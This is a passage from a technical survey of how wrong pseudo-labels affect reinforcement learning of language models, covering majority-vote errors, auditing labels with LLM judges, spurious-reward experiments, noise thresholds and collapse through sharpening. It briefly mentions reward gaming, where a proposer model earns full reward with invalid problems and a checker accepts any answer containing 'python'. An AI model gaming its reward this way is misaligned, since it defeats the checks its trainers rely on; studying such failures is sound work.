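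Reasoning makes a model's remaining errors harder to spot. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. So a reasoning model should produce fewer wrong labels, but its wrong labels will tend to have more votes behind them.

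### Votes compared with computed answers

An audit can only catch cases where the model's most common answer is wrong if it has correct answers from another source. *Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had such answers for all its training questions. Its system writes and answers questions about simple animated videos of billiards, shell games, traffic lights and nine other subjects. A program simulates the events, draws the video and computes the answer. One vision-language model acts as both proposer and solver, and the solver attempts each question eight times, usually choosing among four to six options.

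Zhu and colleagues based the training rewards on the computed answers, never on votes. But they kept the solver's attempts, so they could work out which label a vote would have assigned. They did this for 7,420 groups of eight attempts from the runs with a 4B and an 8B model. The first and fourth rows below are calculated from the shares they report.

| Result of the vote | 4B | 8B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
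| The right option wins | 35.9% | 41.4% | 38.7% |
| A wrong option wins, though at least one attempt was right | 23.2% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| All eight attempts agree on a wrong option | 21.3% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| A wrong option wins, with no attempt right and no unanimity | 12.3% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| Tie, so no label | 7.2% | 10.4% | 8.8% |

The vote would have given a wrong label to 52.5% of the groups, or 57.6% of those that got a label. In half of the wrongly labeled groups, the solver had chosen the right option at least once. That doesn't mean it partly understood the question, because eight random guesses among six options include the right one 77% of the time.

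Unanimous errors are the hardest for an auditor to catch, because a second vote would probably repeat them and a rule that keeps only high-agreement questions would probably retain them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these errors self-consistent, and counts an error as self-consistent when all 15 sampled responses repeat the model's wrong default answer. In *Tempo-Zero*, the larger model made far fewer unanimous errors than the smaller one, but its overall share of wrong labels was only about nine percentage points lower.

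The 52.5% error rate is not typical of majority votes. The proposer's reward was highest for questions the solver got right about half the time, and the questions got harder as the solver improved. The task was also hard for the 8B model, whose accuracy on held-out videos was 25.9% before training and 42.8% at its best. By comparison, stronger models' majority votes were wrong 21.6% of the time on Ma and Zhang's competition problems.

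Computed answers also need checking, because the solver sees only a sample of the frames, and the program may count three events where those frames show only two. Zhu and colleagues recomputed all 49,525 answers from the sampled frames and discarded 403, either because the new answer differed from the original or because the frames didn't show enough to determine an answer.

### When the auditor is wrong

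Most generated questions don't come from a simulation that could supply the correct answer, so researchers usually ask a stronger model to judge the labels. Huang and colleagues estimated the accuracy of R-Zero's first-iteration labels at 79% using GPT-4o and 71% using Gemini. GPT-4o judged 200 questions and Gemini 500, which gives margins of sampling error of about 6 and 4 points. The difference is therefore 8 ± 7 points, so at least one of the estimates is probably off by more than chance. This difference doesn't measure how much the two models disagree, because they judged different samples. Measuring that would require both to answer the same questions.

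Estimates of label accuracy are safer to compare within one audit than across audits. GPT-4o's estimates for R-Zero fell from 79% to 63% over three iterations, a drop of 16 ± 9 points. The last step, from 69% to 63%, is a drop of 6 ± 9 points and could be due to chance. Comparing GPT-4o's 79% for the first iteration with Gemini's 48.8% for the third would greatly exaggerate the decline. Even a comparison within one audit assumes that the auditor is equally reliable on every set of questions, which may not hold here because R-Zero's questions got harder.

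Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for an auditor's mistakes. Its sensitivity *q*₁ is the share of correct labels it accepts, and its specificity *q*₀ is the share of wrong labels it rejects. If the true accuracy is *θ*, the auditor accepts a share *p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀) of the labels. Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

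Suppose an auditor accepts 90% of correct labels (*q*₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (*q*₀ = 0.7). It will overestimate label accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and underestimate it when the true figure is above 75%. If GPT-4o had these error rates on R-Zero's questions, its measurements of 79, 69 and 63% would correspond to true accuracies of about 82, 65 and 55%, a decline of 27 points instead of 16. These rates are only an illustration, since Huang and colleagues didn't measure GPT-4o's. An auditor with low sensitivity also marks many correct labels as wrong, which would distort any experiment that trains on the labels it rejects.

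People have to check some of the auditor's verdicts to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁, and this is worthwhile only if the auditor is good. Suppose 67% of the labels are correct, and people check 100 correct and 100 wrong ones. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about ±8 points for the auditor above, even if it judges an unlimited number of labels. Having people check 200 random labels directly would give ±6.5 points. With an auditor that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of label, the margin shrinks to about ±3.5 points.

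The correction may not carry over from one model or question set to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the formula's denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When Mistral Large judged two models' answers to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the denominator was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, and 0.09 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fiedler also found a case in which using one model's calibration for both made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The questions and the solver both change between iterations of a self-training loop, so a calibration from the first iteration may be wrong by the third.

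*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts with those of experts before using the model to find flawed solutions, and it reached an F1 score of 0.90. But F1 combines precision and recall into one number, so it can't replace sensitivity and specificity in the formula.

People also make systematic mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of false and overconfident answers, the two raters marked as incorrect many replies that only asked for missing information, although the instructions put such replies in a separate category. They both made this mistake on all 19 such replies that they had in common. Their agreement was high because they had misread the instructions in the same way, so their marks were no more independent than two samples from one model. A later review of 468 replies changed 247 of the marks.

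### An auditing procedure

The sample should come from the questions that training will use, after any filtering, with a new sample for each iteration. If a share *p* of *n* randomly sampled labels is correct, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 70% accuracy, this is 9 points for 100 labels, 6.4 for 200, 4 for 500 and 2.8 for 1,000. A sample of 200 is enough to tell a good dataset from a poor one, but detecting a five-point decline between iterations takes well over 1,000 labels per iteration.

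The formula assumes that errors are independent, but generated questions often repeat a template. If a solver mishandles one template, twenty questions built from it add little more information than one. Ma and Zhang handle a similar problem by bootstrapping. They resample their questions at random many times, keeping all the results for each question together, and calculate the margin of error from the spread of the estimates. An auditor of generated data can resample whole groups of near-copies in the same way.

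It also pays to divide the sample by vote share and difficulty, because the average can hide a lot. *MILES* (2026) found that high-agreement labels were more accurate than the full set of votes on every benchmark it tried. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which gives extra votes to answers that code execution supports, found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. The measure of difficulty should come from outside the vote, for example from the size of the problem or a stronger model's success rate. Here is an invented audit of a dataset with R-Zero's pass band:

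| Votes for the label | Share of the dataset | Labels checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 25% | 100 | 85% ± 7 |
| 5 or 6 of 10 | 40% | 100 | 68% ± 9 |
| 3 or 4 of 10 | 35% | 100 | 45% ± 10 |

Weighting each row by its share of the dataset gives an accuracy of 64% ± 5. A plain random sample of 300 would have nearly the same margin, so dividing the data into rows adds little precision, but it shows that more than half of the labels in the bottom row are probably wrong. If the loop also keeps unanimous questions, they need a separate row, since *Tempo-Zero* shows how many of their labels can be wrong.

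Labels from different sources also need separate rows, because an average can hide large differences between them. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a loop that generates two kinds of preference label, each marking one of two responses as better. An outside model agreed with one kind more than 60% of the time in every iteration, but with the other only 21.1% of the time in the first iteration and 70 to 80% later. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model labeled grid-navigation problems in two ways. The labels it composed from smaller problems were 99.1% correct in the first round and 93.8% in the twelfth, while every label it produced by answering the full problem directly was wrong.

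For each sampled question, the auditor should decide whether it has exactly one answer before looking for that answer. Otherwise a broken question can pass as a sound one. GPT-4o supplied an answer to every question in the R-Zero audit. On a question with two readings, such as the one about the mayor's 20 houses, its answer might rest on the same reading as the voted label, which would then count as correct. Broken questions can also pass as hard ones. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a proposer rewarded for the solver's failures can get the full reward with an invalid problem. The paper's system therefore checks validity before it measures difficulty. For integrals, a program differentiates the proposed answer and compares the result with the original integrand. For general mathematics, fixed rules remove malformed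 problems and a model judges the rest, which is less reliable.

*Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) checks a question in five steps, looking for stray instructions, language errors, individual conditions that are false, conditions that contradict each other, and missing conditions. Questions need checking even when the answer key is correct. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a generator that hides a known number in a solved problem and asks for it, so the answer is certain, but the wording can still allow several answers or give the number away. A model has to solve each new problem or report one of these two faults. A program compares the model's answer with the hidden number only if the model reports neither.

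The auditor shouldn't see the pseudo-label while working, and should be able to mark a question as ill-posed or undecided. The final figure also needs a stated denominator. If a sample of 200 questions contains 20 that are ill-posed, 126 with correct labels and 54 with wrong labels, label accuracy is 63% over all questions but 70% over the well-posed ones.

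## When wrong labels cancel out and when they mislead training

A team that knows 40% of a dataset's labels are wrong still can't predict how much worse the trained model will be. Several experiments in 2025 suggested that the damage would be small. In 2026, Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong labels used in the best-known of these experiments and found that many were correct. After removing the correct ones, they measured much greater damage.

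### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several different rewards and kept everything else the same. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the true label | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's majority vote | 27.1 |
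| Matching a majority vote that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each response had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so something other than the labels must have produced the 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't, and training on uninformative rewards raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%. In a 2026 revision, they trace this increase to GRPO's cap on probability changes, which can amplify habits the model already has even if the reward is random.

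Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that accuracy on the LiveMathBench benchmark improved only slightly, and that the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. That pattern suggests that the gains came from better formatting. The mechanism is still in dispute, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent gain.

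A higher MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak evidence that it learned anything from the labels. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the uninformative rewards, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same for Llama when it repeated the experiment. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, the rewards other than true labels changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Gupta and Joshi give the same warning about AIME 2024, where TTRL reported its large gain with this model.

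Experiments that corrupt only some of the rewards from a true answer key are more informative, because comparison with a clean run shows what the labels contribute. Gupta and Joshi review one in which Lv and colleagues reversed all the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. The model learned nothing when the rewards were reversed on half the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they were reversed on 30%.

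The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether they affect whole questions or single responses. In another experiment from the survey, Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for all responses to up to 15% of questions, and the results stayed within 2 points of the clean run. Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual responses lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards may explain the difference. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, reversing all 16 rewards leaves them equal, so every advantage is still zero. Reversing just one gives that wrong answer an advantage of +3.9.

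### Removing the right answers from the wrong labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, looked at 20 of the labels that Shao and colleagues had classed as incorrect and found that eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

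To clean the dataset, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each question. They used a program to compare the labels with those answers, and GPT-5 to catch matches the program had missed. They checked samples of the results and revised GPT-5's instructions until a sample of 100 contained no mistakes. They then removed the labels that matched a valid answer, which were 16.4% of the total, leaving 12,769 questions. That figure seems low given the first sample, because if only 16.4% of the labels were right, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more right labels only about 1% of the time. Zhu and Kang describe the 16.4% as a minimum. If some right labels remain, their experiments probably understate the harm.

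After training on the remaining wrong labels for three passes over the data, or about 600 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower than a model trained on true labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box, so it seems to have learned little from the wrong labels beyond the format. With several attempts at each question, it solved fewer questions than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. As the share of wrong labels in the dataset rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

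Random labels, such as an arbitrary whole number from 1 to 1,000, did much more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. Unlike the random reward, which goes to half of all responses whatever they contain, a random label rewards only responses that happen to match it, so most groups probably received no reward and produced no update. In the few groups that received one, training would have strongly reinforced an answer that matched by chance, since one match among 16 answers has an advantage of +3.9.

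Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO on a dataset with 50% wrong labels. These included *DAPO* and PGFC, a method that corrects rewards for a known error rate, and they gave PGFC the true rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean labels, and none clearly beat ordinary GRPO trained on the same noisy labels. PGFC assumes that errors occur at random, but these errors depended on the question.

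Human mistakes did just as much harm. BIRD is a dataset of plain-language questions about databases, each paired with a database query that should answer it. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training items by hand and found errors in 372 of them, or 62%. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, including Llama and DeepSeek models, on the original items and on the corrected ones. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original items. This result is harder to dismiss because it covers several model families and the test questions came from a separately corrected set.

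### A threshold for random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how many errors GRPO can tolerate before it starts to learn the wrong thing. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that don't. Their threshold depends on

*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

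which is also the difference between a right answer's chance of a reward and a wrong answer's. On average, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by *J*/*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore favours right answers as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability *p* of a wrong answer changes at the rate

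d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* is the learning rate. If *J* is positive, *p* falls towards zero, and noise only makes it fall more slowly. If *J* is negative, *p* rises towards 1.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for 1,410 steps while randomly flipping the unit tests' pass/fail results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The scores below are averages over five runs.

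| False positives | False negatives | *J* | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The threshold appears where the theory predicts, and false positives harm training more than false negatives at the same *J*. Noisy runs were still behind clean ones when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that they eventually catch up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

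The derivation assumes that errors are random and depend only on whether an answer is right. It also assumes small updates, fresh samples from the current model, at least an occasional right answer, and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. With such a penalty, training settles at a point that depends on *J*, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

The theory also treats each question separately, so it predicts that the model will get worse at any question where the majority vote is wrong, because *J* is negative there. In the earlier example, where 12 won the vote and 15 was right, the vote rewards neither of the two right answers and five of the six wrong ones, so *J* is −0.83. Yet Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL's average accuracy ended above that of the starting model's majority vote, so the model must have improved on some questions with wrong labels.

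### How other questions correct a wrong label

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at the whole batch. Each question in a batch contributes a gradient, the parameter change computed from its rewards, and the training program applies the sum. In two Qwen3 models with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for only 0.09 to 0.38% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions' gradients accounted for the rest.

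Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions from the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base on which the majority answer was wrong. They estimated, to first order, that the update from the votes still made a right answer more likely on 82% of these questions.

They split the update from the votes into two parts:

vote update = (1 − *β*) × true-label update + misdirection

The number *β* is the shrinkage, the share of the true-label update that the votes fail to deliver. Misdirection is the remainder, which lies at right angles to the true-label update. If *R* is the length of the misdirection relative to the true-label update, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

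(1 − *β*) / √((1 − *β*)² + *R*²)

Shrinkage alone acts much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection sends the parameters somewhere else.

On average, independent random flips shrink the update without changing its direction. Suppose each reward flips with probability *e*. A right answer then earns 1 − *e* on average and a wrong answer earns *e*, so the gap between them falls from 1 to 1 − 2*e*. Subtracting the group's mean removes the reward both kinds of answer share. The expected update is therefore exactly 1 − 2*e* times the true-label update, if the program doesn't also divide by the standard deviation. With 20% flips, the expected update is 60% as long. This agrees with *Rate or Fate?*, where *J* is also 1 − 2*e* when both error rates equal *e*. Chance will push the update from any single batch somewhat off course, but these errors average out over many questions.

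### Errors that share a direction

Wrong votes aren't independent flips, so they might not average out. A hundred steps of equal length in unrelated directions end about 10 step lengths from the start, while a hundred steps in the same direction end 100 away. Label errors that push the parameters in the same direction across many questions are called coherent. For a batch of *B* questions, a share *ε* of which have wrong votes, Wilson and colleagues derive

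*R*² = *ε* · (*s*ₑ²/*s*ₜ²) · [1 + (*εB* − 1)*ρ*ₑ] / [1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ*ₜ]

Here *s*ₑ is the typical size of one question's error, measured perpendicular to the true-label update, and *ρ*ₑ is the average alignment between the errors of two questions. The subscript *t* marks the same quantities for the true-label gradients. If *ρ*ₑ is zero, misdirection disappears as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If *ρ*ₑ is positive, *R* approaches *ε*(*s*ₑ/*s*ₜ)√(*ρ*ₑ/*ρ*ₜ), and no batch size can bring it below that value.

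The table below applies the formula with *ρ*ₜ = 0.02, close to a value measured in the paper, and errors as large as the true-label gradients. "Coherent" means that *ρ*ₑ is also 0.02.

| Wrong labels | *R* with 256 questions | *R* with 4,096 questions | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, unrelated errors | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 50%, coherent errors | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10%, coherent errors | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

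Unrelated errors average out as the batch grows, but coherent errors, which push training in the same direction, leave some misdirection at any batch size. The error rate determines how much remains. At an ordinary batch size, a high rate of unrelated errors can misdirect training more than a low rate of coherent ones.

Wilson and colleagues measured coherence by computing a compressed gradient for every sampled response and recombining the same gradients under different rewards. Even two updates from true labels differ if they come from different questions, with cosines from 0.37 to 0.84 depending on the model. After correcting for this, they estimated cosines of 0.997 to 1.013 between the average vote update and the average true-label update on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (estimates can exceed 1 through sampling error). The widest 95% interval ran from 0.92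 to 1.07. In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the errors of different questions were about as unrelated as the gradients of a random reward.

They then corrupted the true rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either by flipping them independently or by denying the reward to the longest right answers and giving it to the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the estimated cosine similarity between the corrupted-label and true-label updates.

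| Rewards flipped | Independently | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

When 20% of the rewards are flipped, the independent errors don't change the direction of the training update, but the length rule turns it by about 73 degrees. At 30%, the length rule pushes the model slightly away from the right answers.

These figures measure the direction of an update, not the result of a training run. Egashira and colleagues did train a model on arithmetic, using a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. But not every shared error is so harmful. In the tests by Wilson and colleagues, a learned reward model's errors were more strongly aligned than those of the length rule, yet its update had a cosine of 0.982 with the true-label update. The harm also depends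 on the size of the shared error and its direction relative to the true-label update.

The main comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 answers earned the same true reward, because those contribute nothing to the true-label update. In the first batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 92 of the 256 questions were of this kind, and the paper's other counts imply that the model got nearly all of them wrong on every attempt. The vote can still produce an update on these questions, always towards a wrong answer. Including them left the estimated cosine at 0.985, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.07, but raised *R* in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75. The omission is important for self-generated questions because some may be ill-posed, and those would behave in the same way, since they have no right answer.

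Wilson and colleagues also used a varied set of existing mathematics problems. Errors on R-Zero's repeated templates are more likely to be coherent, although the experiments don't test this. In the extreme case, every label shares the same error, and averaging can't remove it.

### How the difference builds up during training

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice for 26 steps, once with labels chosen by vote and once with true labels, using the same questions in the same order. At step 20 of the vote run, the update from the vote labels was 14 degrees away from the true-label update and delivered 98% of it, but the two runs had already diverged. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 points with vote labels and 26.2 points with true labels. The accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote labels and to 84.5% with true labels.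 Training on vote labels produced about nine tenths of the true-label gain in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy.

Part of the single-answer gain came from questions the run never trained on. Of 66 hard test problems whose majority answer was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority answer by step 20, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. This supports the idea that training on some questions helps correct the answers to others, but it also makes the remaining gap harder to explain. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly narrow the gap, so it is probably not caused by wrong labels that happen to mislead training within individual batches.

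A small error that persists between batches may mislead training. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true-label updates. The accumulated error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, slightly faster than the 0.540 of a random walk with the same step sizes. The exponent for the true-label updates was 0.762. If these exponents held over a run a hundred times longer, the error would grow about 15-fold and the true-label updates 33-fold, so the error would shrink relative to the updates. However, nine steps are too few to rely on this extrapolation, and many longer runs on majority votes collapse.

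The votes also have to be recent. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's answers with majority votes from the untrained model. These stale labels were right almost as often as fresh votes, on 33% of the questions instead of 35%. But they delivered only 63% of the true-label update instead of 98%, and *R* rose from 0.24 to 0.29. By the cosine formula, this update was about 25 degrees away from the true-label update, instead of 14. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's votes becoming more concentrated during training.

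Self-play systems often use somewhat stale labels, as R-Zero does within each iteration and R-Diverse does when it replays old questions. The comparison at step 20 covers a single checkpoint, so it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy these systems lose as a result. *Spurious Rewards* used votes collected once from the untrained model and reported a gain of 27.1 points. This is weak evidence that stale labels are harmless, because the same model gained 21.4 points from random rewards.

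### Whether the findings conflict

Zhu and Kang's largest losses are compatible with the results of Wilson and colleagues. In the first batch of the vote run, about 34% of the votes were right, and the questions with right votes helped set the direction for the others. The dataset with 100% wrong labels had no such questions, so nothing in the batch could correct the errors.

Mixtures of right and wrong labels are a fairer comparison, and the studies that used them found similar losses. Zhu and Kang's models lost 1.5 points on average with 10% wrong labels and roughly 3 to 7 points with 50%. Lv and colleagues' Qwen model lost 3.8 points when the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. After 20 steps, training on votes, about two thirds of them wrong, gave single-answer accuracy 2.5 points lower than training on true labels. These numbers come from different models and tests, so they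 can't be ranked. Part of the dispute is about whether to describe training as robust to wrong labels, or the labels as destructive, when the loss is three or four points.

The experiments also differ in several ways that could affect how errors add up.

| | Zhu and Kang | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The model's own wrong answers, fixed before training | A new vote at every step |
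| Passes over the data | 3 | Less than 1 |
| Length of the run | About 600 steps | 26 steps |
| Questions per step | 64 | 256 |
| Model trained on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |

Gupta and Joshi argue that studies reporting robustness used randomly flipped labels, while Zhu and Kang used labels that follow the model's own errors. This difference explains some of the disagreement, but wrong majority votes also follow the model's own errors, and Wilson and colleagues found that those cancelled out.

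Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether a model's own errors harm training when they stay fixed. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, they replaced some true answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer and kept those labels throughout. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models scored close to the clean run. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

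Repeating questions may make wrong labels more harmful. When a question is repeated with the same wrong label, its error points in nearly the same direction each time, so the errors add up instead of partly canceling as they do across new questions. At 64 questions per step, one pass through Zhu and Kang's dataset takes about 200 steps. Their run on wrong labels peaked at around step 200 and then declined, so the decline began at about the time the wrong labels started to repeat. The BIRD runs went through their 600 items ten times. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors could accumulate in this way, but their run used fewer than 7,000 of 29,000 questions and never repeated one.

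This part of the reconciliation is an inference from the timing, and Rahman and colleagues' results count against a simple version of it. They had at most 2,048 questions, so a run of several hundred steps at 64 questions per step would repeat each one many times, and their Qwen models tolerated that repetition. A model can also drift for other reasons during a long run, and the learning rate in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments was five times that of Wilson and colleagues.

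What the model learned before reinforcement learning also seems to matter. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising answers. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning. After that, reinforcement learning improved the model even when 70% of the labels were wrong.

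The gradient measurements at the start of training don't predict Llama's fragility, since its vote updates also had an estimated cosine of about 1, but they may help explain it. Llama's true-label gradients share less of a common direction. Wilson and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.2-3B needs about 66 questions in a batch before the shared part dominates, compared with 37 to 43 for two Qwen3 models. Label errors of the same size would then do more damage to Llama in a small batch. This can't explain Zhu and Kang's losses on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, because that model belongs to the family that tolerated the most noise in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

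A cleaner test would be to train the same model on fixed labels and on refreshed votes with equal error rates, and to compare one pass over the data with several. None of these papers includes that experiment.

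## How training on majority votes ends in collapse

The majority-vote run that Wilson and colleagues measured did nearly as well on single answers as the run with true labels, but it lasted only 26 steps. In longer runs, the model's answers to each question often agree more and more, and the reward approaches its maximum while accuracy falls. In some runs this continues until the model gives the same answer to every question. Part of the collapse comes from the effect of repeated voting on a single question, and the rest seems to depend on how many questions the model trains on.

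### Sharpening on one question

He and colleagues start from the usual objective for this kind of training, which is to maximise

average reward − *β* × KL(model ‖ reference)

The KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and *β* sets the price of drifting. For a fixed reward *r*, the best possible policy takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by exp(*r*/*β*), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A majority vote gives *r* = 1 to every response with the winning answer and 0 to the rest. If the winning answer had probability *p* before the update, its new probability is therefore

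*p*′ = *p* e^(1/*β*) / (*p* e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*)

Each optimal step multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/*β*), which is about 2.72 when *β* = 1. The table shows an example in which the winning answer starts with a probability of 40% and another answer starts with 35%.

| Optimal steps | Winning answer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
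| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The formula doesn't take correctness into account, so even if the rival is the right answer, three steps cut its probability from 35% to 4%. This concentration of probability on the answers the model was already most likely to give is called sharpening.

The calculation uses each newly updated model as the reference for the next step. With the original model as a permanent reference and *β* = 1, the winning answer would stop at 0.64. A permanent reference may help very little in practice, because the penalty weights used are so small. He and colleagues tried a weight of 0.005, which delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They suggest that the training oscillated between the reward and the reference. A simpler explanation is that, by the formula, the odds can grow by a factor of e^200 at *β* = 0.005, so even the best policy under the penalty puts practically all its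 probability on one answer.

Their theorem is that the winning answer's probability converges geometrically to 1. In the limit the model produces only responses with that answer, in the same proportions as before training. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The same answer wins every vote.
2. Every update raises the winning answer's probability.

The proof needs a stronger version of the second assumption, in which every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. Otherwise the probability could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off below 1. Under the theorem, the gap between the probability and 1 shrinks to e^(−1/*β*) of its size at each step, but this rate holds only if every update goes all the way to the optimum. Real training takes one small step per vote. With *β* = 1, updates that go a tenth of the way would close about 6% of the gap per step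 once the probability is close to 1, compared with 63% for full steps.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most frequent answer had 7 to 15% of the samples at the first step, 18 to 40% by step 10, 80 to 91% by step 20, and at least 98.5% by step 50. The same answer led throughout. Their main experiments use eight samples per vote, so the first assumption is less certain to hold in them. If two answers are nearly tied, chance in the first few votes may decide which one takes over.

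Training can avoid sharpening if it also rewards uncommon answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026) study this for a single question in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. In their simplest case, an answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and an added term of weight *c* pulls the answers towards equal probability. With ten possible answers, one answer always takes over if *c* is below 0.10, and the answers always end up equally likely if *c* is above about 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. If the leading answer starts with a share *M* below one half and the others are equal, it takes over unless *c* exceeds (10/9)*M*(1 − *M*). This threshold is 0.18 when the leader has 20% of the probability and rises towards 0.28 as its share approaches half, so a takeover is easier to prevent early.

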